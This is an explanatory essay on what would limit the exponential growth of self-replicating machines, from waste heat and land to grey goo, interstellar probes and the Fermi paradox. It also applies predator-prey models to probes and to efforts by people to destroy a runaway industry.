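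Nuclear fusion would need far less land. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that seawater holds enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to supply energy for 25 billion years at today's rate of use. If engineers can build such reactors cheaply, a lack of fuel won't stop an industry on Earth for a very long time, but its waste heat might.

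### Organisms that poison themselves

Populations can stop growing while they still have plenty of food. Yeast in grape juice turns sugar into alcohol, which damages the yeast's own cells. Most wine yeasts stop fermenting when the alcohol reaches about 12–16%, so wine made from very sugary juice is sweet with leftover sugar.

Suppose each new cell leaves behind an amount of waste c, nothing removes it, and growth stops when the total reaches W. The carrying capacity is then W/c, and extra sugar does not raise it. If something removes the waste, the population can persist at any size that produces waste no faster than it is removed.

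Waste can also harm other species more than the one that makes it. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to build up in the air. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) describes a mass extinction of organisms poisoned by this oxygen, though microbes leave so few fossils that nobody knows how many died. The bacteria that made the oxygen survived, and other organisms evolved to breathe it.

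*The Grass of the Universe* compares this oxygen to the carbon dioxide from industry, which threatens the people who built the industry. An industry that grew by burning fossil fuels would soon cause the same problem. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions doubled every year for five years, they would total about 2.5 trillion tonnes, roughly as much as people have emitted since 1850, and would warm the Earth by about another degree. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so slower growth would only delay the same result.

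Carbon dioxide would not itself stop the machines, because robots don't breathe and a steelworks can run on a planet three degrees warmer. Emissions would limit growth only if governments, or whoever controlled the industry, chose to restrict them. They could do so at the first doubling or never. The industry could also switch to solar or nuclear power, or spend some of its energy capturing the gas.

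### How much warming 1% would cause

Waste heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A computer turns electricity into heat almost at once, and a moving truck turns its energy of motion into heat through friction and braking. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. Heat doesn't stay for centuries as carbon dioxide does, so the warming depends mainly on how much energy the industry is using at the time.

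A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the heat the Earth must lose rises by a fraction x, its temperature must therefore rise by a factor of (1 + x)^(1/4). For 1% more heat, that factor is 1.0025, which raises the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C) by about 0.7°C. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is roughly 1,200 TW, or 60 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level after just under six doublings.

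Balbi and Lingam (2024) derived the same formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability* and checked it against climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44–0.54°C.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by around 3°C. Waste heat at the 1% level would add 2.4 watts per square metre, so in proportion it should cause nearly 2°C of warming.

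Waste heat is currently a tiny problem. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human-emitted greenhouse gases. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) calculates that it amounts to 1/36 of the heat the Earth is gaining each year, so eliminating it would hardly slow global warming.

The table applies the formula, without feedbacks, to the temperature thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier studies.

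| Waste heat | Warming | Doublings from today | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW | 0.7°C | 6 | The 1% level |
| 10,500 TW | 6°C | 9 | Collapse of biodiversity |
| 22,000 TW | 12°C | 10 | Large areas too hot for people |
| 88,000 TW | 42°C | 12 | The Earth starts to lose its water to space |

An industry that doubled every year would go from the first row to the last in about six years. Greater efficiency would not help for long either. If engineers cut the heat from each machine to a tenth, the industry would produce as much heat as before after another 3.3 doublings.

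### Why solar power adds less heat

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is extra heat. Most of the sunlight a solar panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway, and using the panel's electricity releases some of that heat somewhere else. The panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected back to space.

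Balbi and Lingam consider an ideal panel that reflects nothing and turns all its sunlight into useful power. If the surface under it used to reflect 30% of the sunlight, the panel adds heat equal to 30% of the power it produces, compared with 100% for fission and fusion.

Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so the ground beneath them matters more. If a square metre receives 200 watts on average, and the ground reflects 20% of that and the panel 10%, the panel adds 20 watts of heat and delivers 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 120 watts of heat to supply the same 40. On pale desert that reflects 35%, the panel would add 50 watts, still less than half the nuclear figure. On dark ground it might add almost none.

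With the 20-watt figure, panels on all the Earth's land would generate 6,000 TW of electricity, add about 3,000 TW of heat and warm the planet by 1.8°C before feedbacks. Getting the same electricity from nuclear plants would warm it by 10°C. A solar industry could therefore grow a good deal larger than a nuclear one for the same warming, but it would still pass the 1% level about one doubling before it ran out of land. These figures are rough because so many panels would change clouds, winds and local weather.

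Even the 1% level isn't a fixed limit. Blocking 1% of incoming sunlight, for instance with reflective particles high in the atmosphere, would roughly cancel that much waste heat, though it would have side effects and need continuous upkeep.

### Shulman's argument for leaving the Earth

The independent researcher Carl Shulman expects an automated economy to keep doubling until it runs short of something nobody can make more of. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he lists room for solar panels, the Earth's ability to lose heat, and metals as limits. The episode's introduction describes heat as the hardest of these to engineer around.

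An industry with plenty of energy can extract metals from poorer ore, and fusion could remove its need for land. Both solutions use more energy and so release more heat.

Shulman imagines people harvesting 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10,000–20,000 TW. This would give each person more than a million watts, enough to run 50,000 computers as powerful and efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body. If industry needed more, it would have a strong reason to move into space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much sunlight and capacity to lose heat as the Earth. Chips would be easy to move because they could send their results back by radio.

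I think Shulman's range is too high for an Earth that people still want to live on. If the energy came from fusion, 10,000–20,000 TW of heat would warm the planet by 6–11°C before feedbacks. If it came from the sun, covering all the land with panels that yield 40 watts per square metre would not supply enough. Heat is clearly the tighter limit for a nuclear industry, while a solar industry would face serious land and heat limits at about the same time.

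Countries would also need to agree on limits to waste heat, since each country's heat warms the others. Shulman suggests that governments might share out quotas, perhaps by population. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a country that ignored its quota could grow faster than its rivals, at least for a while.

A von Neumann probe is more likely to be limited by weak sunlight than by waste heat, because it has no biosphere to protect and can radiate its heat straight into space. There is almost no light between the stars, and even at Jupiter's distance from the sun, a square metre receives only 1/27 as much as it would near the Earth, so a solar panel there would take 27 times as long to generate the energy used to build it.

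### When heat would stop growth

Recent papers differ widely on how soon we would reach the heat limit. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by 1% a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, expects growth to reach thermodynamic limits in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after someone builds a superintelligent AI. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 15% annual growth, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years.

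Most of this disagreement is about how fast energy use will grow. Twelve doublings take about 840 years at 1% growth a year, 420 years at 2%, and 12 years if the industry doubles annually. Even large errors in the starting figures change the number of doublings by only a few.

The 67-year figure rests on a weak assumption. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the recent 15% growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space.

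Energy use may never grow steadily for long enough to reach these limits. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that the historical record does not fit constant exponential growth. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) notes that annual growth has slowed from about 7% to around 2% since researchers first made such forecasts. In nine of its ten scenarios for the next thousand years, people use less than 650 TW. These are reasonable doubts about an economy that depends on human workers, but they apply much less to one that can build its own workers.

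### Microscopic replicators that eat the biosphere

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial bacteria might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People later called this scenario *grey goo*. Freitas tried to calculate how fast it could happen. Nobody has built such a machine, and some chemists doubt that anyone can.

Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. With no other limits, the descendants of one replicator could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

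Living things would supply the replicators with fuel as well as carbon. An average square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which holds around 100 megajoules (MJ) of usable energy, at least ten times what sunlight provides in a day. Ordinary rock has almost no usable energy, so machines that consumed rock could grow only as fast as sunlight allowed. Freitas estimates that they would need 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on land, even if they started well spread over the continents.

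Waste heat would soon become a problem for replicators that ate the biosphere. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of them would release 100 MJ. To keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, they would have to start replicating more slowly when their total mass reached only 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the mass of living things. From then on they could add only a fixed mass each day, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

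The replicators could multiply faster if they heated the Earth more, up to the temperature at which their food would boil. The table shows Freitas's estimates of how long the final doubling would take.

| Earth's average temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming in this simple model) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
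| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Satellites could therefore detect fast replicators by their heat. Slow ones might escape satellite detection, but they would need years, and people could still find them by sampling soil and water. Plants would also grow back during that time. Freitas estimates that the replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to keep ahead of regrowth. He concludes that people would have plenty of warning.

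In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) argues that the slowest case, which takes about 20 months, makes sense only if the replicators are meant to stay hidden until they have consumed everything. People would notice the loss of a city such as New York even if thermometers showed no warming. Finney also objects to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, since plants need only about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas defends his figure on the grounds that early machines would probably be wasteful, and Drexler's figure of 0.1 MJ depends on methods that nobody knows how to design.

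A more basic problem is that the biosphere doesn't contain enough energy for the 20-month case. That case implies that the final doubling alone would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only 10²³ joules. The replicators could get more energy from sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Releasing heat fast enough to warm the planet by 4°C would use up all the energy in the biosphere in about four months.

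The error seems to come from multiplying 100 MJ by the mass of all living things, although Freitas says only about 23% of that mass could become machines. His figure for the carbon in living things is also about twice what the Weizmann Institute's more recent estimate implies, and using the lower figure would shorten the time further. The heat limit is real, but it would provide much less warning than Freitas claimed.

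Replicators that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide could avoid the heat limit for longer. Freitas considers airborne machines, each about half a micrometre across, that copy themselves every 46 minutes. If they began evenly spread through the atmosphere, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later, leaving plants in the dark. If they started from one place, this would take longer, because winds would need about a month to carry them around the world. Once they covered the sky, they would shade one another, like duckweed on a full pond, and grow at a constant rate. They would then need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

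## Crowding and distance in a spreading population

Duckweed can run short of room long before it covers a pond. If a patch starts in the middle and each new plant stays beside its parent, most of the plants soon have neighbours on every side. Only those at the rim can spread into open water, even though most of the pond may still be empty.

### Growth at the edge

Suppose a population spreads outwards from one point. Its edge moves at a steady speed v, and the space behind the edge fills to k individuals per unit of area. After a time t the population occupies a circle of radius vt, so

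N = πkv²t².

The population then adds 2πkv²t individuals per unit of time. Dividing by N gives growth per head of 2/t. If the population spreads in three dimensions, it fills a sphere, so N rises as t³ and growth per head is 3/t.

Neither v nor k affects these two rates. A population that spreads this way across a surface grows at 20% a year after ten years and 2% a year after a hundred, even if an individual with room around it could still copy itself every day. Each doubling takes longer than the last. A circle has to widen by 41% to double its area, so the next doubling takes 41% as long as the population has already been spreading. For a sphere, the figure is 26%.

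### The speed of the front

How fast the edge moves depends on both copying and movement. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, set out the standard model, which the statistician Ronald Fisher and the mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov proposed independently in 1937. It adds random wandering to the logistic equation. Along a line, if n is the density at position x,

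∂n/∂t = rn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x².

The last term describes the movement of individuals from crowded places to emptier ones. D measures how far they wander in a given time. On a flat surface, the average squared distance from the starting point after time t is 4Dt.

At the very front, the population is too thin for crowding to matter. Suppose the density there falls off with distance as e⁻ᵇˣ. As the front advances at speed v, the density at a fixed point rises at a rate of vb per head. Copying supplies r of that and wandering supplies Db², so v = r/b + Db. The lowest speed this allows is

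v = 2√(rD),

which occurs when b = √(r/D). Kolmogorov and his colleagues proved that a population with a sharp edge settles down to exactly this speed. Because of the square root, a replicator that multiplies four times as fast spreads only twice as fast.

Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, checked the idea against the spread of muskrats, large rodents introduced to central Europe in 1905. Skellam took the area the animals occupied in different years from maps published in 1930. If the front moves at a constant speed, the square root of that area should rise in a straight line over time, and it nearly did. This supports a steady speed but does not test the formula's value for that speed, because Skellam did not measure r and D separately.

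Skellam's other example shows how little fertility affects the speed of spread. Oaks had spread about 600 miles north through Britain since the ice retreated. Skellam assumed 300 generations and a very generous nine million offspring per tree surviving to maturity. The front would then advance about four times the typical distance between a parent and its offspring in each generation, so that distance must have been at least half a mile. Acorns do not fall that far from the tree, so Skellam concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried them, unless oaks had survived the ice in scattered pockets. With only nine offspring per tree, the front would still have advanced 1.5 times the typical distance per generation, so a millionfold difference in fertility changes the speed less than threefold.

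### Machines that block one another

Machines that build their copies right beside them stop growing exponentially within a few generations. Freitas and Merkle consider identical units packed together on a flat surface, such as lunar factories that get their materials from the ground beneath them. Doubling stops after three generations if the units are triangular, four if they are square and five if they are hexagonal, because other units then cover every side of those in the middle. After that, only units on the boundary can replicate. In one layout for square units, the population after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8. This gives 16 units after four generations, the same as doubling, but only 148 after ten generations instead of 1,024, and 688 after twenty instead of about a million.

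Designers could postpone this by starting in many widely separated places, or by letting the machines move. A cargo ship travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can reach the far side of the world in three weeks, so an AI-directed industry on Earth that doubles once a year could put its new factories wherever there is suitable land. It would keep growing exponentially until land ran short everywhere. Shipping times would matter much more if it doubled every few weeks.

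A microscopic replicator that cannot propel itself would spread far more slowly. Suppose machines one micrometre across double every 100 seconds in still water and move only because water molecules jostle them. D for a particle of that size is about 4 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second, so the front would advance roughly three metres a year. Winds and currents would carry the machines much further, and the distance would then depend mostly on the weather.

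### Probes that feed on gas

Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, models tiny probes that sweep up hydrogen as they fly through an interstellar cloud. A probe can copy itself once it has collected its own mass. Osmanov estimates that this takes about six years at 1% of the speed of light in a cloud with 10,000 atoms per cubic centimetre. A hundred probes would become roughly 6 × 10³³ after travelling for 650 years and 6.5 light years.

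The six years do not fit Osmanov's probe size of 0.1 micrometres. By the paper's own formula, a probe that small would collect its mass in about a day, and one that took six years would be nearly 2,000 times larger. Osmanov and Berezhiani (2021), in *Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes*, used probes with a radius of 0.1 millimetres, allowed for the gas they would burn as fuel, and gave a replication time of two and a half years.

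The probes would reach the edge of the cloud long before they used up its gas. If each took six years to copy itself, the final swarm would weigh about as much as the Earth, and a cloud 6.5 light years across would weigh 300 million times more. Osmanov and Berezhiani point out that exponential growth must end at the edge, because new probes have to travel further to find material. If the gas outside were 10,000 times thinner, at one atom per cubic centimetre, a probe would need 25,000 years to collect what it collected inside the cloud in two and a half years.

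### Tipler's probes and the reply of Newman and Sagan

A probe that lives off moons and asteroids has to cross several light years of almost empty space to reach each new star. How much this would slow its descendants became part of an argument about extraterrestrial life. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed, some would have reached the Earth by now. Tipler (1980) extended the argument to self-copying machines. He expected any species that communicated between the stars to develop such machines eventually and use them to explore the Galaxy, according to *More Recent Developments*. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), both Hart and Tipler found that a single species' probes could cross the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Since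 no probes are here, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent species exists.

Newman and Sagan had already objected that Hart confused the speed of a ship with the speed of the settlement front. A new colony might need centuries or millennia before it could launch ships of its own. Phoenicians founded Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, and Spaniards reached America, but each step came long after the one before.

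They also expected population growth to be slow. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had shown that emigration cannot sustain growth of 2% a year for long, even at the speed of light. By the geometry above, a population that fills a sphere of radius R, whose edge moves at speed v, can grow by at most 3v/R per head. At light speed this limit falls to 2% a year when R is 150 light years, and humanity would fill a sphere of about that size in 500 years. Any civilisation that lasts must therefore restrain its growth, and in their model a low r means a slow front. They calculated that the nearest civilisation could have reached the Earth only if it had lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion years if its population did not grow at all.

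This argument is stronger for colonists than for probes. Crowded worlds need population control, but the speed of the front depends on growth at the frontier, where there is still plenty of room. Eric Jones simulated interstellar settlement and found that the front could hardly move slower than a tenth of the ships' speed. Newman and Sagan replied that Jones got this result because his colonists kept multiplying exponentially.

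Newman and Sagan modelled expansion as a kind of diffusion, but a probe could move on without population pressure. Its designers could have each probe build a few copies and aim them at stars further out. Skellam had pointed out that even a slight, steady drift in one direction eventually carries a population further than random wandering does.

### Freitas's probe and the time between stars

Freitas and Merkle describe *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) as the first quantitative engineering study of a complete self-copying probe. The ship would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and cruise at 12% of the speed of light. On arrival, it would land a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years, the seed would grow into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would take another 500 years to build one new ship. Robots would collect the fuel from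 the planet's atmosphere.

The seed could start building the ship immediately, but with so little equipment it would need 390,000 years. Building the factory first saves nearly all of that time, even though the factory doubles only about once every 52 years. If it doubled every year, as Binder thinks an automated economy on Earth might, the seed would reach full size in ten years.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give a formula for how much such an improvement would speed up the front. If probes travel a distance d at speed v, and each takes time T to build the next one, the front moves at d/(d/v + T). The table is calculated for trips of 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, which take 100 years each.

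| Time to build the next probe | Speed of the front (% of light speed) | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.9 | 11 million years |
| 100 years | 5.0 | 2 million years |
| 10 years | 9.1 | 1.1 million years |
| 1 year | 9.9 | 1.01 million years |

The first row is close to Freitas's estimate of about ten million years to explore the Galaxy. Cutting the time at each stop from 1,000 years to 100 makes the front move more than five times as fast, but cutting it from ten years to one adds only 9% to the speed, because the probes already spend most of their time travelling.

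The number of stars within reach also limits the number of probes. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, assume 4.3 suitable stars in every 10,000 cubic light years. At a tenth of light speed, probes can reach at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ × t³ of these stars in t years. If the number of probes doubles every 500 years, it reaches this limit after 10,500 years, with 2.1 million probes, one for each star within reach. Continued doubling at that rate would require a trillion stars by year 20,000, when only 14 million would be within reach. Once the probes reach the limit, their next doubling takes about 2,700 years instead of 500.

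Valdes and Freitas accordingly found that building probes ten times as fast, in about 50 years instead of 500, multiplied the number of stars explored by only roughly 10 to 100. Within about 100 light years, self-copying probes explored more slowly than ordinary probes that a civilisation built at home and sent to one star each. Beyond that distance, self-copying probes were faster, though ordinary probes that each visited many stars could compete with them out to about 1,000 light years.

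### How far the front can go

Distance limits how fast replicators can spread, but not how many there can eventually be. A population spreading at 1% of the speed of light reaches the same stars as one spreading at 10%, only later. The final number depends on how many stars have usable material and how many machines each star can support.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues show that expansion would stall if the stars stood still and suitable ones were too far apart for the probes to reach. But stars drift past one another at around 30 kilometres a second, which carries existing settlements along and brings new targets within range. A front moving at only that speed would cross 100,000 light years in about a billion years, less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

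### Why nobody has seen a probe

Distance is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of visible probes. In a letter to *Physics Today*, Leonard Ornstein summarised Tipler as claiming that the Galaxy would be so full of these machines that we could not have missed them. That may be true of probes that consume whole planets, but one that used much less material would be easy to miss. Freitas calculated that the atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter holds enough fuel for about ten trillion of his ships, so fuelling a few would not visibly deplete it.

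Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks that self-copying probes should have saturated the Galaxy if several civilisations had launched them, but describes our exploration of the solar system so far as cursory. Mining on an asteroid would be hard to distinguish from natural processes. Ellery suggests looking on the Moon, where a probe's nuclear reactors might have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium.

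Probes might also have visited the Earth and since disappeared. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that if settlements eventually die out, the Galaxy can settle into a state where some suitable systems are occupied and others are empty. Occupied systems can form long-lived clusters with large empty regions between them, and the Earth could be in one of those regions. Geological change could have erased the traces of a visit long ago.

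The absence of probes counts against the combined claim that another civilisation arose early enough, that it launched probes which kept copying themselves, and that they are still here and easy to see. It does not show which part is false. Perhaps nobody built any. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* notes that Newman and Sagan thought a civilisation could not be both long-lived and fast-expanding, though such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every time. Other probes might have hunted them down, or copying errors might have ended each line after some number of generations, a claim Ashworth (2022) re-examines in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*. The missing probes are therefore only weak evidence that self-copying machines cannot work, because we would also see none if nobody had tried to build one.

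## Predators and deliberate destruction

A predator differs from a shortage of ore or room because it multiplies by consuming the population it limits. If foxes catch more rabbits, they raise more cubs, and the next generation of rabbits faces more foxes. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently described this feedback with a pair of equations. For N prey and P predators,

dN/dt = rN − aNP

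dP/dt = eaNP − mP.

Here r is the prey's growth rate without predators, a is the share of the prey that each predator catches per year, e is the number of young predators raised per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. Both populations stay constant when

N = m/(ea) and P = r/a.

The prey's growth rate does not affect the number of prey. Suppose each fox catches 10% of the rabbits a year, foxes raise one cub for every 200 rabbits they eat, and m is 0.5 a year.

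| | Rabbits | Foxes | Rabbits eaten per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits grow at r = 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rabbits grow at r = 2 | 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| r = 1, and foxes die half as fast | 500 | 10 | 500 |

If rabbits breed twice as fast, they feed twice as many foxes, and the number of rabbits stays the same. That number changes only if the foxes change, for example by living longer or hunting better.

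In this simple version, populations that start away from the balance point cycle around it forever, with each peak in rabbits followed by a peak in foxes. If the rabbits also compete for food, the swings shrink and the rabbits settle at the same number, m/(ea), as long as their food could support more than that.

### Predators that get full

These equations assume that a fox with ten times as many rabbits around it eats ten times as many. Suppose instead that each fox eats 200N/(1,000 + N) rabbits a year, which is 100 when there are 1,000 rabbits but never more than 200. Even with unlimited rabbits, each fox then raises at most one cub a year, so the foxes' growth rate cannot exceed 0.5. Rabbits with an r of 1 can multiply faster than that. Once there are enough rabbits, each fox eats nearly all it can, the number of rabbits per fox rises every year, and the rabbits keep increasing until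 something else stops them.

Not all predators fill up easily. *Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles* (Korpimäki, Banks and Klemola, 2025) reports that breeding kestrels and three owl species in western Finland killed voles in proportion to vole density, even at the highest densities observed. Kills by two larger owl species levelled off.

### Voles without weasels

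Vole numbers in northern Europe rise and fall 50- to 300-fold every three to five years. To see how much predators contribute, Finnish researchers fenced and netted four one-hectare plots to keep out weasels, stoats and birds of prey. By the second summer, there were over 20 times as many voles inside as outside. The voles inside then ate most of their winter food and crashed almost to zero. In a later experiment, extra winter food prevented the crash inside the fences but made no obvious difference outside, where predators kept the voles too scarce to run out of food.

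The fences also stopped voles from leaving, which may account for part of the 20-fold difference. In open country, where the researchers trapped weasels and stoats and removed birds' nest sites, autumn vole numbers doubled in peak years and quadrupled in years when voles were scarce.

Radio collars showed that predators caused 99% of summer vole deaths. They killed 0.5–2% of the voles a day while the population was growing, but 9% a day while it was declining. To replace those losses, each surviving female would have needed 11 young every three weeks, more than anyone has ever recorded. The predators reached this rate without outbreeding the voles. Weasel numbers follow vole numbers with a delay of 9–12 months, and Korpimäki and colleagues think the weasels can catch up because a shortage of winter food first halts the voles' growth.

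Predators usually have much smaller effects than this. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance* (Holt, Davies and colleagues, 2008) combined 40 British cases, nearly all about birds, and found that prey were on average 1.6 times as abundant without predators. In 12 cases, prey did worse without them. At the other extreme, common terns in western Scotland fledged almost 32 times as many chicks in places free of American mink, an introduced predator. Prey increased about 2.8-fold on average where gamekeepers controlled the predators, usually several kinds at once, and 1.4-fold elsewhere. One reason for the difference may be that when only one predator disappears, another eats the prey it would have taken.

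Counts of deaths alone can overstate how much predators limit a population. Predators kill at least 90% of the snowshoe hares at Kluane in the Yukon, according to *Does coat colour influence survival?*, but some of those hares would otherwise have starved or been killed by a different predator.

### Why the world is green

The ecologists Hairston, Smith and Slobodkin argued in *Community Structure, Population Control, and Competition* (1960) that plants, carnivores and decomposers run short of resources, but that predators usually keep herbivores too scarce to run short of food. Fretwell summarises their reasoning in *The Regulation of Plant Communities by the Food Chains Exploiting Them* (1977). Most plants have some grazer that could make them rare, yet the world is green, so something must be holding the grazers back, most likely predators.

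The Finnish voles fit this rule well. But herbivores may be short of food even in a green landscape, because many leaves are tough, poisonous or poor in nitrogen. Murdoch (1966), in a critique with the same title, also warned that every population is in some sense unique, which makes any such rule difficult to establish.

### Plants that leave their enemies behind

If enemies limit a species, it should do better where those enemies are absent. Ecologists call this *enemy release*, and it is one explanation for why some introduced plants spread aggressively. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) examined 16 European plant species at five sites in Europe and seven in Australia. Insects and other herbivores had done 6.55 times as much damage to the leaves in Europe as in Australia. The advantage was not clearly smaller for species that had been in Australia longer.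 Leaf damage is only indirect evidence, though, since a plant can lose many leaves and still spread.

Other evidence is mixed. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* counted 105 tests that supported enemy release, 101 that questioned it and 42 with inconsistent results. Support came mainly from comparisons of the same species in its native and introduced ranges. Comparisons between introduced and native plants growing in the same place were more likely to count against the hypothesis. An introduced plant may therefore escape many of its old enemies without having fewer than the native plants it competes with.

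Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, cite evidence that the release from enemies may last only about 50 years, because local enemies adapt and old ones arrive. They think many successful invaders carry heavy loads of enemies but grow fast enough to tolerate them.

### What would eat a machine

Like an introduced plant, the first self-replicating machines would face no predators that had evolved to live on them. Microbes can corrode steel, but far too slowly to stop an industry that maintains its equipment. People who steal copper cable are a little more like predators, because they profit from each theft. Another machine could gain more by taking a robot's parts, since refined metal and working chips would take far more effort to produce from ore.

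Such a predator might eventually appear. But if that took 50 years, as it may for an introduced plant to regain its natural enemies, an industry that doubled every year would reach the limits of land and waste heat first.

The more obvious threat to machines is people who want to stop them. Destroying machines doesn't produce more human defenders the way eating rabbits produces more foxes, so machines that multiply twice as fast do not automatically face twice as much opposition. On the other hand, foxes usually run short of food before they have caught the last rabbit, whereas a government can go on paying people to search for the last machine.

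### Destroying machines faster than they multiply

As with any steady hazard, defenders who destroy a fixed share of the machines each year can eliminate them only if that share exceeds r.

In practice, defenders may only be able to destroy a certain number of machines each year. If that number is C, then

dN/dt = rN − C.

The two terms are equal at N = C/r, but this balance is unstable. Defenders eliminate a population of machines smaller than C/r, while a larger one multiplies faster than they can destroy it.

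Suppose that machines double every year, so r is 0.693, and that defenders can destroy 1,000 a year. Growth and destruction balance at 1,443 machines. If the defenders start when there are 1,000 machines, they destroy them all in about 20 months. If they wait three more years, there are 8,000 machines, adding more than 5,500 a year. Destroying 1,000 a year would then reduce the machines' growth rate only from 0.69 to 0.57. To finish in the same 20 months, the defenders would need to destroy 8,000 a year.

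If people have three doublings to notice a problem and agree on a response, they have three years for an industry that doubles once a year, but five minutes for a microscopic replicator that copies itself every 100 seconds.

After a single attack that destroys 90% of the machines, the survivors need to double only about 3.3 times to restore their original number. Machines from elsewhere can also refill a cleared area. In Kielder Forest in Britain, an experiment to reduce weasel numbers failed because weasels kept moving in from outside, according to Korpimäki and colleagues.

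### Sites that are hard to hide

A self-replicating industry would be easier to find than a robot hiding in a forest. Supplying one terawatt, about a twentieth of the power people use now, would take a thousand large power plants or about 25,000 square kilometres of Binder's thin solar panels, and satellites could see either. The power plants could not move, and the people running them might be able to shut them down without destroying anything.

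Defenders would not have to stop every machine, because each sector depends on the others. In the earlier economy of machine works and power stations, losing all the power stations would stop the machine works too. Chip plants would be especially hard to replace because each takes years to build. Stocks of spare chips would delay the effect of losing those plants, and existing robots could keep working for a while.

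I think fixed sites would make a self-replicating industry fairly easy to stop in its first few doublings, if governments agreed to do it, but would help much less later. An industry eight times as large may have eight times as many plants of each kind, spread over more countries, so losing a few matters less. It can support more repair crews and guards. People might also depend on the same power stations for heat, water and food, in which case shutting them down would do great harm. Political resistance could also keep many of the plants from being built.

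### Probes that hunt probes

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that copying errors could make some von Neumann probes prey on the others, which might explain why nobody has seen any probes. Dismantling another probe could take less energy than mining an asteroid.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this idea with a model of 500 stars. Prey and predator probes at each star followed the Lotka–Volterra equations, and some of both kinds travelled to neighbouring stars. In the basic case, each star's resources could support 20,000 prey, and predator births balanced deaths when there were 1,000 prey. The populations rose and fell, then settled. When growth rates or resources differed between stars, the populations kept rising and falling, but many prey still survived.

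In the basic case, predators removed about 95% of the prey, leaving roughly half a million across the 500 stars. Forgan concludes that predators would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain their absence. However, the rates in the model are invented, and a thousand small probes around a star might be easy to miss.

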